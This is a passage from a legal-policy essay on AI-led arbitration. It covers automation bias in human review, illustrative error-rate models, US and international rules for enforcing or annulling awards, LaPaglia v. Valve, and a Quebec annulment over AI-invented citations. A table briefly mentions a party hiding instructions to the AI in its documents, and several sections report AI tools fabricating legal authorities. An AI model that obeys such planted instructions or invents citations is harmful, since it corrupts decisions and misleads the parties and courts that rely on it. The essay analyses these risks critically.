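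A high score may also take little skill. The trademark owner won 67% of the domain-name disputes, so a program that always chose the trademark owner would score 67%.

One of the insurance disputes depended on a disputed fact, whether a truck was stolen before or after its owner insured it on 19 December 2002. The insurer said it was stolen the day before, and the owner said it was stolen four days after. India's National Consumer Commission believed the owner because a court had accepted the police report.

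GPT-4o-mini also sided with the owner and relied on the police report. But it worked from a summary that language models had made from the Commission's own decision. The researchers withheld the outcome from the model, but someone who has already reached a decision tends to present the facts in a way that supports it. The model didn't have to go through the original papers or decide whether the police had investigated properly.

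*Judge AI* tests legal reasoning separately from disputes over facts, because everyone in the experiment received a statement of agreed facts. It therefore doesn't show how AI would handle the electrician's $20,000 claim if the contractor said the site manager's email was a forgery.

Independent experts could mark AI and human decisions without knowing which is which, though the Polish exam suggests that this takes a lot of work. Stanford Law School's *Legal AI's Legibility Problem* describes a proposal for public bodies to test legal AI, with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as one candidate. A company that sells an AI decision service stands to gain from choosing a test that favors its product.

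### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

A human reviewer may miss a mistake because of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice and give too little weight to other information. Anchoring is a related problem, in which the first figure a person sees pulls their own estimate towards it. If the AI's draft awards the electrician $12,000, the arbitrator may consider $10,000 or $14,000 but not zero.

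Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on judges who receive advice from algorithms. Professional judges have been prone to anchoring in experiments with invented cases, but the review found little sign that judges rely too much on algorithms in practice. Most of this evidence comes from American criminal courts, where software estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date.

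The first randomised trial in a working court covered 1,891 cases. Judges who received the software's recommendation followed it 70% of the time, but their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who didn't receive it. The judges would often have reached the same decision without the recommendation, so the 70% is not the share of decisions that the software changed. In Virginia, the influence of a similar tool on sentencing seems to have declined over time.

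Judges who override the software don't always improve on it. In a study of 62 judges, some did better than the algorithm, apparently because they picked out relevant details that it didn't have. Others did worse. For example, they were more likely to jail defendants with an address in another state, although such an address was a poor predictor of misconduct. A 2019 laboratory experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that people made better predictions with an algorithm's advice than without it, but worse ones than the algorithm made alone.

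This is only partly reassuring for AI-led arbitration, because a judge given a risk score still has to write the reasons, while an arbitrator given a draft award receives them already written. Karp and colleagues report that the models' judgments at first seemed legally sound even to the Polish examiners, who saw the faults only when they read more closely. The examiners were experts who had set out to mark the work, and an arbitrator with a small fee and many similar cases may not read as closely.

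In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green later examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the checking the policies expect of them. In his view, the policies therefore create a false sense of security and help agencies and software suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm a bad system does. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the human check works before the public decides whether to allow the algorithm.

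The court studies are a partial reply, because judges do reject algorithmic advice and some do it well. A reviewer can also catch gross mistakes, such as an award that orders the wrong party to pay, and gives the parties someone to hold responsible. But neither point meets Green's demand for evidence. It seems just as reasonable to ask a private forum that advertises human review how many mistakes its reviewers catch.

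### When review makes the result worse

Let *e* be the share of AI drafts that reach the wrong result, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *s* the share of correct drafts that the reviewer spoils. The final error rate is

*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of wrong drafts and spoils 2% of correct ones. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases with a weaker and a stronger AI. All the figures are illustrative.

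| | AI wrong in 10% of cases | AI wrong in 2% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 100 | 20 |
| Wrong drafts the reviewer corrects | 40 | 8 |
| Correct drafts the reviewer spoils | 18 | about 20 |
| Wrong awards at the end | 78 | about 32 |
| **Final error rate** | **7.8%** | **3.2%** |

The reviewer improves the weaker AI's results but worsens the stronger one's, because the stronger AI makes fewer mistakes to catch and produces more correct drafts to spoil. A reviewer who catches 40% of the stronger AI's mistakes helps only if they spoil fewer than about 0.8% of its correct drafts.

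Counting how often arbitrators change the AI's drafts wouldn't reveal this problem. With the stronger AI, the reviewer changes about 28 drafts, and about 20 of those changes are mistakes, but the count alone might suggest careful work. A forum could learn more by giving its arbitrators practice cases in which some drafts contain deliberate errors and others are sound.

Mistakes also differ in size, so a reviewer who catches the few badly wrong awards could be worth having even if they introduce a larger number of small errors.

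With the weaker AI, review prevents 22 wrong awards in 1,000 cases. If each review takes an hour and costs $200, preventing one wrong award costs about $9,100. That is less than half of the electrician's claim but more than 20 times a $400 claim.

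## When courts enforce or annul an award made with AI

If the electrician wins $12,000 in an AI-led arbitration and the contractor doesn't pay, the electrician has to ask a court to confirm the award and then enforce the judgment. The arbitrator and the American Arbitration Association can't take the money from the contractor's bank account and, unlike a marketplace, they don't hold the disputed money.

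The contractor may well pay without a court case, partly because a court would probably side with the electrician. If courts refused to enforce awards made with AI, the contractor could treat the award as advice. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards* doubts that sophisticated businesses would agree to arbitrate on those terms.

### Confirmation and annulment in the United States

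Under section 9 of the Federal Arbitration Act, the winner has a year to ask a court to confirm the award, if the parties agreed that a court could enter judgment on it. The court "must" grant the request unless it annuls, modifies or corrects the award. A loser who wants the award annulled has three months to notify the winner and must prove one of the grounds in section 10. The AI problems in the table are illustrative.

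| Ground in section 10 | Possible AI problem | Obstacle for the loser |
|---|---|---|
| Someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or undue means | The winner hid instructions to the AI in its documents | Finding the instructions |
| The arbitrators were evidently partial or corrupt | The AI tends to favour companies over consumers | Courts look for a person's interests and relationships |
| The arbitrators were guilty of misconduct, such as refusing to hear important evidence | The AI's summary left out an email, and the arbitrator never read the original | An oversight may not count as a refusal |
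| The arbitrators exceeded their powers or made no final, definite award | The contract called for a human decision, but the arbitrator let AI decide | Showing who decided |

An ordinary mistake is not grounds for annulling an award. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld an award that contained a clear factual error, according to Perkins Coie's *Ninth Circuit Upholds Arbitrator Award Containing Clear Factual Error*. That court does allow annulment if an award is "completely irrational" or shows "manifest disregard of the law". But an arbitrator who relies on a case invented by AI, believing it to be real, isn't knowingly disregarding the law, so even that mistake might not justify annulment.

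### Whether a fully automated award is an award at all

Letters Blogatory argues that US courts can't confirm a fully automated award under the Federal Arbitration Act. It bases this on what Congress meant by "arbitrator" in 1925, and deliberately leaves aside whether AI can reason or exercise judgment.

The US Supreme Court has held that a statute keeps the meaning it had when Congress passed it. Legal and general dictionaries from 1910 and 1913 define an arbitrator as a person. Under section 7 of the Act, arbitrators sign the summons and witnesses "attend before" them. Section 10 lists corruption and misconduct, among others, which are also human failings. If an arbitrator has to be a person and an award has to come from an arbitrator, a decision by AI alone isn't an award.

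The lawyer David Evans reaches the same conclusion in *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026). Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than the main argument. For example, Evans says that section 9 requires the arbitrators to sign the award, but it does not.

Evans also warns of a "vacatur gap", in which section 10 would not protect the loser against invented facts or biased training data because software can't take a bribe or have a hidden loyalty. The warning seems overstated for fraud, because section 10 covers an award that a party obtained by fraud, whether a person or software made the decision. For most other faults, the gap looks real. It also makes the definition of "arbitrator" more important, because if a fully automated decision did count as an award, section 9 would require courts to confirm it and section 10 would offer few grounds to annul it.

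The opposing view is that, under the Act, courts enforce whatever procedure the parties chose. Evans discusses its main defender, the law professor Imre Szalai, in the second part of *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026). Szalai argues that the Act is flexible about what counts as arbitration. The merchants who campaigned for the Act wanted quick and inexpensive decisions, which AI can supply. On this view, if two companies knowingly choose an AI system, a court has no good reason to deny them what they agreed to.

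Evans and Letters Blogatory both reply by citing Hall Street v. Mattel (2008), where the Supreme Court held that parties can't add their own grounds for annulment to those in the Act. They infer that parties can't change the meaning of "arbitrator" either. That doesn't quite follow, because Hall Street limited what parties can ask of a court after an award, whereas the Act largely leaves the choice of arbitrator to them. The dictionary evidence is the better reply to Szalai, although it depends on judges continuing to read old statutes this way. Letters Blogatory concedes that courts have sometimes given party autonomy more weight than it thinks they should, and is reluctant to predict the result.

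Even if Evans is right, the winner of a fully automated case might still have a remedy. Evans accepts that parties who agree to be bound by a coin toss have made a contract, and the same would apply to parties who agree to be bound by an AI's decision. The winner could presumably sue for breach of that contract, but would have to start a new lawsuit instead of asking a court to confirm an award. David Horton has argued that because the federal Act covers only decisions by a person, each state can choose whether to enforce decisions made by AI.

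AI-led arbitration has a stronger legal basis. According to Letters Blogatory, a court could probably confirm an award that AI drafted and a human arbitrator issued. Evans agrees, provided that the arbitrator has the time, information and expertise to assess the draft and is free to reject it. An arbitrator who only looks for obvious errors wouldn't meet that standard.

### Awards from another country

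If the loser's property is abroad, the winner needs a court there to enforce the award. Under Article V of the New York Convention, that court may refuse on a limited number of grounds. Some, such as an invalid arbitration agreement or an award on a matter outside it, usually have little to do with who wrote the award. Four others matter more for AI:

- The loser couldn't present its case. For example, AI might decide on a legal argument that neither side had raised, which gives the loser no chance to answer it.
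- The tribunal or the procedure didn't match what the parties had agreed, as when they banned AI drafting and the arbitrator used it anyway.
- A court in the country where the arbitration took place has annulled the award. Dutch law, for instance, requires a human arbitrator, so a Dutch court could annul a fully automated award.
- Enforcement would violate the public policy of the country where the winner wants to collect.

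The Convention doesn't expressly require an arbitrator to be human, as Ast and Ortolani pointed out in the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate. Ortolani added that some countries let companies serve as arbitrators, so there can hardly be a universal rule that only people may do so. But he noted that such appointments are very rare, and that a company is a legal person while an AI system isn't. Nappert, who thought an award might need a human element, argued that giving reasons depends on knowledge, which has historically required someone who knows. Ast replied that courts should judge the quality of the reasoning, not its origin, since a senior lawyer can also invent a fact.

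Ast would let a court refuse to enforce an award on the ground of faulty procedure if the arbitrator signed an AI draft without evaluating the case. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Can AI-Assisted Arbitral Awards Survive Enforcement Under the New York Convention?* applies this ground only if the parties' rules, or an order in the case, restricted the use of AI or required the arbitrator to disclose it.

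Ast's reading seems better when the parties chose a particular arbitrator, because part of their agreement was that this person would decide. It helps the loser less if the parties accepted rules under which AI makes a preliminary decision. Ortolani went further and imagined a contract that requires the arbitrator to sign whatever AI produces. He compared the resulting award to a consent award, in which a tribunal records a settlement, except that the parties wouldn't have agreed on the content.

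All three thought consent could remove some, but not all, of the legal risk. Nappert said parties can waive objections about procedure but not objections based on public policy. Ast would use public policy mainly to protect people who couldn't understand what they were accepting.

### LaPaglia v. Valve

In 2025, the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed a case involving an arbitrator's alleged use of AI without ruling on that issue. The facts below come mainly from the court's decision, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025).

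John LaPaglia bought computer games on Steam, an online store owned by Valve. He claimed that Valve had broken competition law and overcharged him by about $3,267, or $9,800 if tripled as the law allows. Under Steam's terms, the dispute went to the American Arbitration Association, where arbitrator Michael Saydah heard it with 22 similar claims. After a two-week hearing, Saydah ruled for Valve on 7 January 2025 and awarded LaPaglia nothing.

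LaPaglia asked the court to annul the award, arguing that Saydah had combined the claims without his consent, refused to hear relevant evidence, and outsourced the decision to AI. Reynolds's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* reports that Saydah issued the award over the holidays, 15 days after the final written arguments. According to Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025), LaPaglia also alleged that Saydah had talked about using AI to write articles and about wanting to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galapagos Islands.

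The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025) reproduces the rest of LaPaglia's evidence. The award contained unsourced statements that, according to LaPaglia, nobody had put in evidence. One was that the games platform Roblox had done well with horror elements. LaPaglia called this false because Roblox was a children's game, but Roblox does host user-made horror games, so the statement may have been true. A law clerk had also asked ChatGPT whether the Roblox paragraph looked AI-written, and the answer was yes.

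ChatGPT's opinion is poor evidence, because people also write clumsily and repetitively. The unsourced statements are more troubling, but a person could have added them after a web search. Valve answered that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's lawyer in the arbitration for submitting citations that AI had invented. It also pointed out that the new petition included a quotation from an 1853 case on arbitrators who delegate, but that the quotation wasn't in that case.

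Steam's terms promised a neutral arbitrator and a written decision with reasons. LaPaglia argued that an arbitrator who hands the decision to someone or something else exceeds the powers the parties gave, whether or not AI is accurate. He cited Move v. Citigroup (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit annulled an award because one of the arbitrators was an impostor who lacked the required qualifications. The court couldn't tell whether the impostor had influenced the result, and it treated that uncertainty as sufficient reason to annul.

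The judge in LaPaglia's case never assessed this argument. Federal courts can hear only certain kinds of case, and the Federal Arbitration Act doesn't by itself give them jurisdiction over awards. In Badgerow v. Walters (2022), the Supreme Court told federal courts to decide whether they have jurisdiction by looking only at the request to confirm or annul, not at the dispute behind it. LaPaglia's competition claims came under federal law, but his request for annulment concerned the arbitration agreement, which is generally a matter of state law.

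The other possible basis for federal jurisdiction was a dispute between citizens of different states over more than $75,000, but the award was for zero. LaPaglia argued that he could recover legal fees if he won a new arbitration, and that fees of at least $65,200 would be reasonable. Added to the maximum damages of $9,800.16, those fees would bring the total to $75,000.16. The judge said that he hadn't supported such a fee figure in his petition and that the court couldn't count the fees anyway. She dismissed the case on 9 December 2025. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June.

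### Jules v. Andre Balazs Properties

Five months later, the Supreme Court made it easier for some people to return to federal court. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Supreme Court*, Adrian Jules had sued a former employer in federal court for discrimination under federal law, and that court had paused the lawsuit for arbitration. The arbitration ended in an award of $34,500, according to Fox Rothschild's *US Supreme Court Decides That Federal Courts Have Jurisdiction to Vacate* (2026), well below the $75,000 threshold.

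On 14 May 2026 the Court held unanimously that a federal court that has paused a lawsuit for arbitration can also confirm or annul the resulting award. Appeals courts had disagreed about this. DLA Piper (2026) reports that three had limited Badgerow to cases that reach a federal court only after the award, while a fourth had applied it to every case. The College of Commercial Arbitrators notes that the Court also considered this more efficient, since one judge can handle the case before and after the arbitration.

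Access to federal court can now depend on where someone files first. LaPaglia went straight to arbitration, so the ruling wouldn't have helped him. If he had filed his competition claims in federal court and the judge had paused them for arbitration, he could have returned to the same judge to argue that AI had decided the case. A customer may therefore have a reason to sue even when they expect the court to send the case to arbitration.

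This wouldn't help the electrician. A $20,000 dispute over an ordinary building contract normally involves no federal law and falls below the $75,000 threshold, so it belongs in state court before and after the award. State judges may therefore be the first to decide many challenges to AI-led awards in small cases.

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

The Quebec Superior Court did reach the question in April 2026, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). The case concerned Osman, an adult residential care company that said a public health authority owed it about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period when it had beds available but received no payment.

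Their agreement gave Osman 90 days to submit a written notice of disagreement. The authority issued its final refusal in November 2021, and Osman submitted the notice in August 2024. After a half-day hearing, the arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, dismissed the claim as too late.

Osman and its trade association then checked the authorities in Jeanniot's analysis. They couldn't find the article he attributed to a legal scholar. Three court rulings he cited didn't exist, and their reference numbers led to unrelated cases. An earlier arbitral award he cited was also fictitious. He had cited nothing else to support his own reasoning.

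The judge, Martin Sheehan, first rejected the argument that the award violated public policy by shortening the legal time limit for claims. A mistake of law isn't a reason to annul an award in Quebec, and the province's Court of Appeal had already upheld a similar notice requirement. An arbitrator could therefore lawfully have reached the result Jeanniot did.

Sheehan annulled the award anyway, because Jeanniot hadn't followed the agreed procedure. He held that an arbitrator must not delegate the decision, because the parties choose an arbitrator for that person's judgment. He added that writing reasons is part of deciding, since people often discover that a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it, and that deliberations are confidential to ensure that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion.

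Under Sheehan's test, the court asks whether there was a significant breach of the agreed procedure. It then weighs the nature of the breach, whether it undermined the integrity of the arbitration, and how far it affected the award. A minor irregularity that couldn't have changed the outcome doesn't justify annulment. Here the invented authorities were central to the reasoning, and a proper check might have led Jeanniot to reconsider, so Sheehan found that the breach had probably affected the award significantly. He ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

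Under the ruling, arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks and translators, and Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool. He said an award might survive if AI had played a minimal part in it or had affected only a less important issue.

Sheehan didn't require expert evidence that AI had been involved. Applying the civil standard of proof, which is whether something is more likely than not, he inferred from the invented authorities that Jeanniot had delegated the decision. But according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, Jeanniot told Global Arbitration Review that he had written the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities, which he didn't check.

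The invented citations fit either account. If Jeanniot's account is true, AI supplied the footnotes but not the decision, so "delegation" is the wrong word. The annulment would still be defensible, because the arbitrator would have cited legal authorities without reading them. But the case is weaker evidence than it first appears of how a court would treat an arbitrator who lets AI choose the winner.

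### If the reasoning is sound but nobody decided

Fake citations made the Quebec case unusually easy to prove. Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance on AI when there are no fake citations.

Suppose arbitrators sign 100 AI drafts without reading them, and five of the drafts cite a case that doesn't exist. The losers in those five cases have evidence like Osman's, while the other 95 have an award that looks normal. If better AI cuts the number of drafts with invented cases to one, 99 losers would lack such evidence, even though the arbitrators are no more careful than before. Arbitrators can also protect themselves by checking the citations and still let AI decide the case.

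A court would need evidence from outside the award to establish that the arbitrator delegated the decision. The platform's records might show that an arbitrator approved a long draft after four minutes, which would be hard to explain. But an unedited draft proves little, because the arbitrator may have read it carefully and agreed. Under the AI Arbitrator's rules, the parties can't call the arbitrator as a witness. The confidentiality of deliberations, one of Sheehan's reasons for forbidding delegation, could also make delegation harder to prove.

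Ast would require a record of which AI tools the arbitrator used, why, the prompts given, and how a person checked the results. The record would protect careful arbitrators as well as losing parties. It would be more convincing if the software created it automatically, since an arbitrator who skipped the review has a reason to claim it happened.

A losing party who proves that the arbitrator didn't decide the case might still not get the award annulled. Mayer Brown explains that English law requires a "substantial injustice", meaning that the tribunal might well have reached a different conclusion if it had acted properly. That would be hard to show if the AI's reasoning was sound. Sheehan's test also considers the effect on the award, though he treated delegation as a serious breach in itself. In Move v. Citigroup, by contrast, uncertainty about the impostor's influence helped the party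 seeking annulment.

These tests work best when the loser's complaint is that the result may be wrong. A party who paid for a particular person's judgment and didn't get it has a complaint even if the result is right. The electrician and the contractor would have a narrower complaint, because they agreed to let AI make a preliminary decision. But they also paid for a human arbitrator to review that decision, and a court can't tell from the award alone whether the review happened.

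## The loss of precedent and appeal

When a court confirms the electrician's award, it makes the contractor pay but leaves the law as it was. Other builders don't learn whether an email from a site manager is enough to authorise extra work. If the arbitrator got that question wrong, the loser normally can't appeal. In a public court the loser could have appealed, and the ruling might have answered the question for the whole trade.

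### Why private forums make too little law

*Adjudication as a Private Good* (1979), by the economist William Landes and the law professor and later judge Richard Posner, explains why private judges have little incentive to set precedent. A judge produces a decision for the parties and sometimes a rule for everyone else. A private judge can charge for the decision but not for the rule, because anyone can follow a published rule without paying. Economists call such a rule a public good, and markets tend to produce too little of these goods.

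Suppose a clear ruling on emailed approvals would save 1,000 builders $50 each in legal advice, and that writing and publishing it would add $3,000 to the cost of the arbitration. The ruling would be worth $50,000 in total, but the electrician and the contractor would get only $100 of that between them. They have no reason to pay for it. (The figures are illustrative.)

A private forum also has reasons not to announce rules. Its competitors could use them for free, and a clear rule prevents disputes that would have brought in fees. If several forums did announce rules, the rules might conflict, and there would be no higher court to choose between them.

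The argument is weaker when the people who benefit from a rule already pay for the forum together, as the members of a trade association might. An AI system that drafts the award could also draft an anonymous version for publication at almost no extra cost. But parties who chose arbitration for its privacy might still refuse to let the forum publish it.

### Fiss's case against settlement

In *Against Settlement*, Fiss (1984) argues on political rather than economic grounds that judges are public officials whose job is to interpret the values in texts such as the Constitution and put them into effect, not just to end quarrels. But judges can't seek out questions to answer, so if the parties to a school segregation case settle, the court loses its chance to interpret the law, and the parties may "secure the peace, but not racial equality".

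Fiss also objects that settlements reflect the parties' wealth. Suppose a claim is worth $10,000 on average at trial, and the trial would cost the claimant $4,000. The claimant is then better off accepting any offer above $6,000. A claimant who needs the money immediately may take less.

Arbitration partly meets this second objection, because an arbitrator hears both sides and decides who is right. It does less to meet the first, because the parties choose and pay the arbitrator, who answers to no public body and usually decides in private.

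One objection is that few lawsuits resemble a school segregation case. Fiss answers that important cases take up a far larger share of a court's effort than of its caseload, and that nobody can reliably identify them in advance. He opposes treating settlement as a perfect substitute for judgment, but he doesn't want to force anyone to litigate.

Later critics thought Fiss had been too negative about settlement. Moffitt (2010), in *Three Things To Be Against*, suggests that to someone who thinks of settlement simply as agreement, "Against Settlement" might as well have been titled "Against Autonomy". Issacharoff and Klonoff, in *The Public Value of Settlement*, argue that settlement can also benefit the public. One benefit is that once a court has answered a legal question, settling the next thousand cases that raise it saves money without depriving the public of much new law.

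Fiss is most convincing on disputes that raise an open question of public law, such as many discrimination claims. But he was writing about cases already in court, and his worry about sorting them applies much less to a buyer who wants a refund for a missing parcel.

### How a stock of precedents shrinks

In *Legal Precedent*, Landes and Posner (1976) compared precedents to a company's machines. Precedents are useful for years, but they lose value as conditions change, and new decisions have to replace them.

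Let *S* be the number of useful precedents, *A* the number that courts add each year, and *d* the share that becomes obsolete each year. Next year's stock is

(1 − *d*) × *S* + *A*.

The stock stops changing when the courts add as many precedents as they lose, so that *A* = *d* × *S*. In the long run, therefore,

*S* = *A* ÷ *d*.

Suppose 5% of precedents become obsolete each year and courts add 100. The long-run stock of precedents is 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000. If cases move to private forums and courts add only 40 a year, the stock eventually falls to 800. The table shows how long that takes. All the figures are illustrative.

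| Years after the change | Useful precedents |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,940 |
| 10 | about 1,520 |
| 20 | about 1,230 |
| 50 | about 890 |
| Long run | 800 |

The stock of precedents falls by only 3% in the first year, although the courts are producing 60% fewer of them. Lawyers might not notice the change for a decade, and a recovery would be just as slow.

There is some evidence for treating *d* as constant. Chang and Miller (2024), in *Decay of Precedents in State Supreme Courts*, found that citations to an American state supreme court decision fall by roughly the same ratio each year. The true rate may be higher than 5%. Black and Spriggs (2013) found that the US Supreme Court's citations to its own decisions drop by 81% between a decision's first and 20th years, and that citations to those decisions in the federal appeals courts drop by 85%. At a constant rate, that is a decline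 of 8% to 10% a year. At 10%, half of the eventual loss would come within seven years instead of 14.

Citations can exaggerate how quickly a precedent loses its value, though. Landes and Posner point out that a rule might be so clear that nobody litigates over it, so courts would never cite it even though everyone follows it. They think such rules are rare. Judges may also cite a recent case that repeats an old rule instead of the case that created it.

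The model also gives every precedent equal weight, though some matter far more than others. In Chang and Miller's sample, 10% of the published opinions had never been cited by a later court. Losing 60 decisions out of 100 could therefore harm the law very little or a great deal, depending on which ones are lost.

### Which cases leave

Suppose the 100 new precedents each year come equally from ten areas of law. If private forums take 60% of the cases in every area, each area gets four new precedents a year. If they instead take every case in six areas, those six get none, and their law eventually becomes entirely out of date. The total stock of precedents falls to 800 either way.

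American arbitration clauses look more like the second situation, because companies put them in so many consumer and employment contracts. No area of law has lost all its cases, since public authorities can still sue and some workers are exempt. But legal questions that arise mainly between companies and their customers may now reach court much less often.

Some areas of law also need new decisions more than others. Landes and Posner measured the age of the lower-court decisions that federal appeals courts cited in 1974 and 1975. The average was 15.7 years in cases about contracts and injuries, 8.3 in labour cases and 4.0 in civil rights cases. If the number of new decisions had been steady, those ages would imply that about 6%, 12% and 25% of precedents became obsolete each year. The data are half a century old, and a growing caseload would lower the average ages. Still, the order is plausible,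 and it suggests that a shortage of new rulings would affect workers in labour disputes sooner than builders in contract disputes.

Repeat players can also influence which cases become precedents. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in 1974 that they can settle cases likely to produce a rule that hurts them and fight those likely to produce one that helps. An arbitration clause gives a company another way to do this, because the company can invoke the clause in a worrying case and leave a promising one in court.

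The best argument against these concerns is that routine disputes make almost no law. Most county court judgments in England and Wales are default judgments, which settle no legal question. Most marketplace refund claims would never have reached a judge, so a platform that decides them does not reduce the number of precedents.

That seems right for the great majority of cases, but the amount at stake doesn't reliably show which cases are the exceptions. The Concepcions sued AT&T over about $30 in sales tax, and their case led to one of the most important American rulings on arbitration. A forum that decides a million small disputes may decide a few like theirs, and the parties may not realise which ones they are.

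### Private forums that follow their own decisions

Some private forums build something like precedent. The domain-name policy requires panels to publish their decisions in full except in unusual cases. Panels often cite earlier decisions, although they don't have to follow them. The World Intellectual Property Organization, one of the providers, also publishes a guide to the views that most panels share. Anyone who receives a complaint can therefore see how panels have treated similar addresses.

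Arbitrators who hear sports disputes or claims by foreign investors against governments also regularly cite earlier awards, and many of those awards are public. So Landes and Posner's argument doesn't rule out precedents from private forums. But in the domain-name system, one organisation wrote the policy for every provider and made publication part of it, so the providers didn't have to decide individually whether publishing was worth the cost.

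These precedents are also narrower than a court's. Domain-name panels mostly interpret the same three-part test and have no authority over trademark law, as the court made clear when it disregarded the panel's decision on barcelona.com.

Awards in ordinary commercial arbitration are usually confidential, so an arbitrator can apply court precedents for years without producing any new ones that the public can use. Private precedent can be worse than none if only one side can read it, as in the batch procedure the Ninth Circuit rejected in Heckman.

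### Training awards as hidden precedent

The AI Arbitrator was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards, which neither the electrician nor the contractor can read. If those awards influence its decisions, they function partly as precedent.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the awards concerned extra work that nobody had approved in a signed order, and the arbitrators rejected 80 of those claims. The AI might learn to favour rejecting such claims. But perhaps most of the 80 contracts expressly required a signature, while the electrician's contract doesn't. The electrician's lawyer could explain that difference to a judge if the earlier cases were public, but doesn't know about it because they aren't.

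A court weighs precedents by their authority and reasoning, so one ruling from a higher court can outweigh many from lower courts. A model trained on past awards may instead reproduce the most common outcome.

The American Arbitration Association's rules limit the AI to the parties' submissions, which stops it from openly relying on an old award that neither side has mentioned. But this limit can't remove what the model learned from the awards it was trained on, and the rules don't mention those awards.

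A human arbitrator who has decided 50 construction cases also brings experience from awards that the parties can't read. However, one arbitrator's tendencies affect only that arbitrator's cases, while a model's could affect every case on the platform. Parties can also look into an arbitrator's background and object.

If the software looks up particular awards during a case, the forum could remove the names and show those awards to both sides. The influence of training is harder to show. The forum could at least publish how many training awards dealt with each common issue and which side won, so that the electrician's lawyer would know which assumption to argue against.

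### Hall Street v. Mattel

A mistake the AI learned in training would matter less if the loser could appeal. In the United States, two companies can't create a right of appeal simply by agreeing that a court will review the arbitrator's legal reasoning.

Hall Street Associates owned a site in Oregon that the toy company Mattel had rented. Tests found a toxic chemical in the well water, and Hall Street wanted Mattel to pay for the clean-up. While a lawsuit was under way, the two companies agreed to arbitrate that claim. Their agreement, which the judge approved, required the court to overturn any award that rested on a legal error.

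The arbitrator first decided for Mattel. He held that the state's drinking-water law was about human health and so wasn't one of the environmental laws the lease required the tenant to follow. The judge considered this a legal error and sent the case back, and the arbitrator then decided for Hall Street.

In 2008 the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the companies couldn't expand the court's review in this way. The opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relies on the word "must" in section 9 of the Federal Arbitration Act and on the listed grounds for annulment, which concern extreme conduct such as fraud. The majority also feared that full review would make arbitration merely a step before a lawsuit.

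Justice Stevens replied in dissent that the companies had negotiated the agreement fairly and that courts would have enforced it before the Act existed. His point is strong when both parties are companies with lawyers. Arbitration's defenders usually say that the parties should get the procedure they chose, and these parties had chosen review.

The Court left open whether state law could allow broader review, and some states do allow it. In California, parties can get court review for legal error if their agreement makes that intention plain, according to Advocate's *Arbitration award appeals* (2026). Texas courts have also given parties more freedom to agree on review, as Dykema's *The New AAA/ICDR Appellate Rules Need Careful Consideration* explains. In England, a party can ask a court for permission to appeal on a point of law unless the agreement rules this out. This lets courts keep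 making commercial law from arbitrated disputes, although many standard arbitration rules exclude these appeals.

### Appeals to another arbitrator

Parties who want an appeal can also agree to a private one. Under the American Arbitration Association's *Optional Appellate Arbitration Rules* (2013), the loser has 30 days to appeal to a panel, normally of three arbitrators. The loser must show either a material and prejudicial legal error or a clearly wrong finding of fact. The panel usually decides from documents, and the Association expects the process to take about three months. At JAMS (2025), the panel also has three members unless the parties agree to a single arbitrator.

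There is some demand for private appeals. In a 2011 survey of lawyers at large American companies, 52% of those who didn't use arbitration cited the lack of an effective appeal, according to Anderson Kill's *Appellate Procedures in Arbitration* (2023). Yet the Advocate article, by two JAMS arbitrators, says many lawyers still don't know that private appeals exist. One provider, CPR, says in its *Appellate Arbitration Procedure* that it "does not wish to encourage widespread appeals".

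The price also rules out appeals in small cases. Carroll (2013) put the Association's fee at $6,000 for each party that appeals, more than twice the price of an entire AI-led case, and the appellant also has to pay the panel. An electrician who had lost a $20,000 claim would need a 30% chance of winning the appeal to break even, before paying the panel. An appeal over a $400 claim would lose money even if it were certain to succeed. The Association's rules exclude most standard consumer contracts anyway.

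A private appeal can correct a mistake for the two parties, but the result normally stays confidential, so it cannot guide later cases as a public appeal decision can.

### Why the loser should start the appeal

A forum could try to prevent mistakes by spending more on every case. Shavell (1995) argues in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* that appeals may achieve the same accuracy at lower cost, because losing parties often know when a decision is wrong.

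Suppose a forum gets 100 of its 1,000 cases wrong. Spending an extra $500 on each case would cost $500,000 and might prevent 50 mistakes. Alternatively, the forum could allow appeals at a cost of $3,000 each. If 60 losers appeal against wrong decisions and 40 against correct ones, the appeals cost $300,000. If the appeal panel corrects 50 of the 60 wrong decisions and leaves the correct ones alone, the forum gets the same improvement for $200,000 less. (These figures are illustrative too.)

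The saving depends on losing parties recognising mistakes in the award. The electrician knows about the site manager's email and will notice if the award ignores it. A customer without a lawyer may not notice that the arbitrator applied the wrong legal test, particularly if the award gives only brief reasons.

The possibility of appeal can also improve decisions that are never appealed. *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives* (Shavell, 2006) points out that decision-makers who expect a higher body to correct their mistakes have a reason to get the case right the first time. An AI model has no reputation to protect, so any such incentive has to act on the company that runs it.

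Many appeals waste money, though. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, notes that about three-quarters of American appeals fail. He suggests letting losing parties ask for a short preliminary review before committing to a full appeal.

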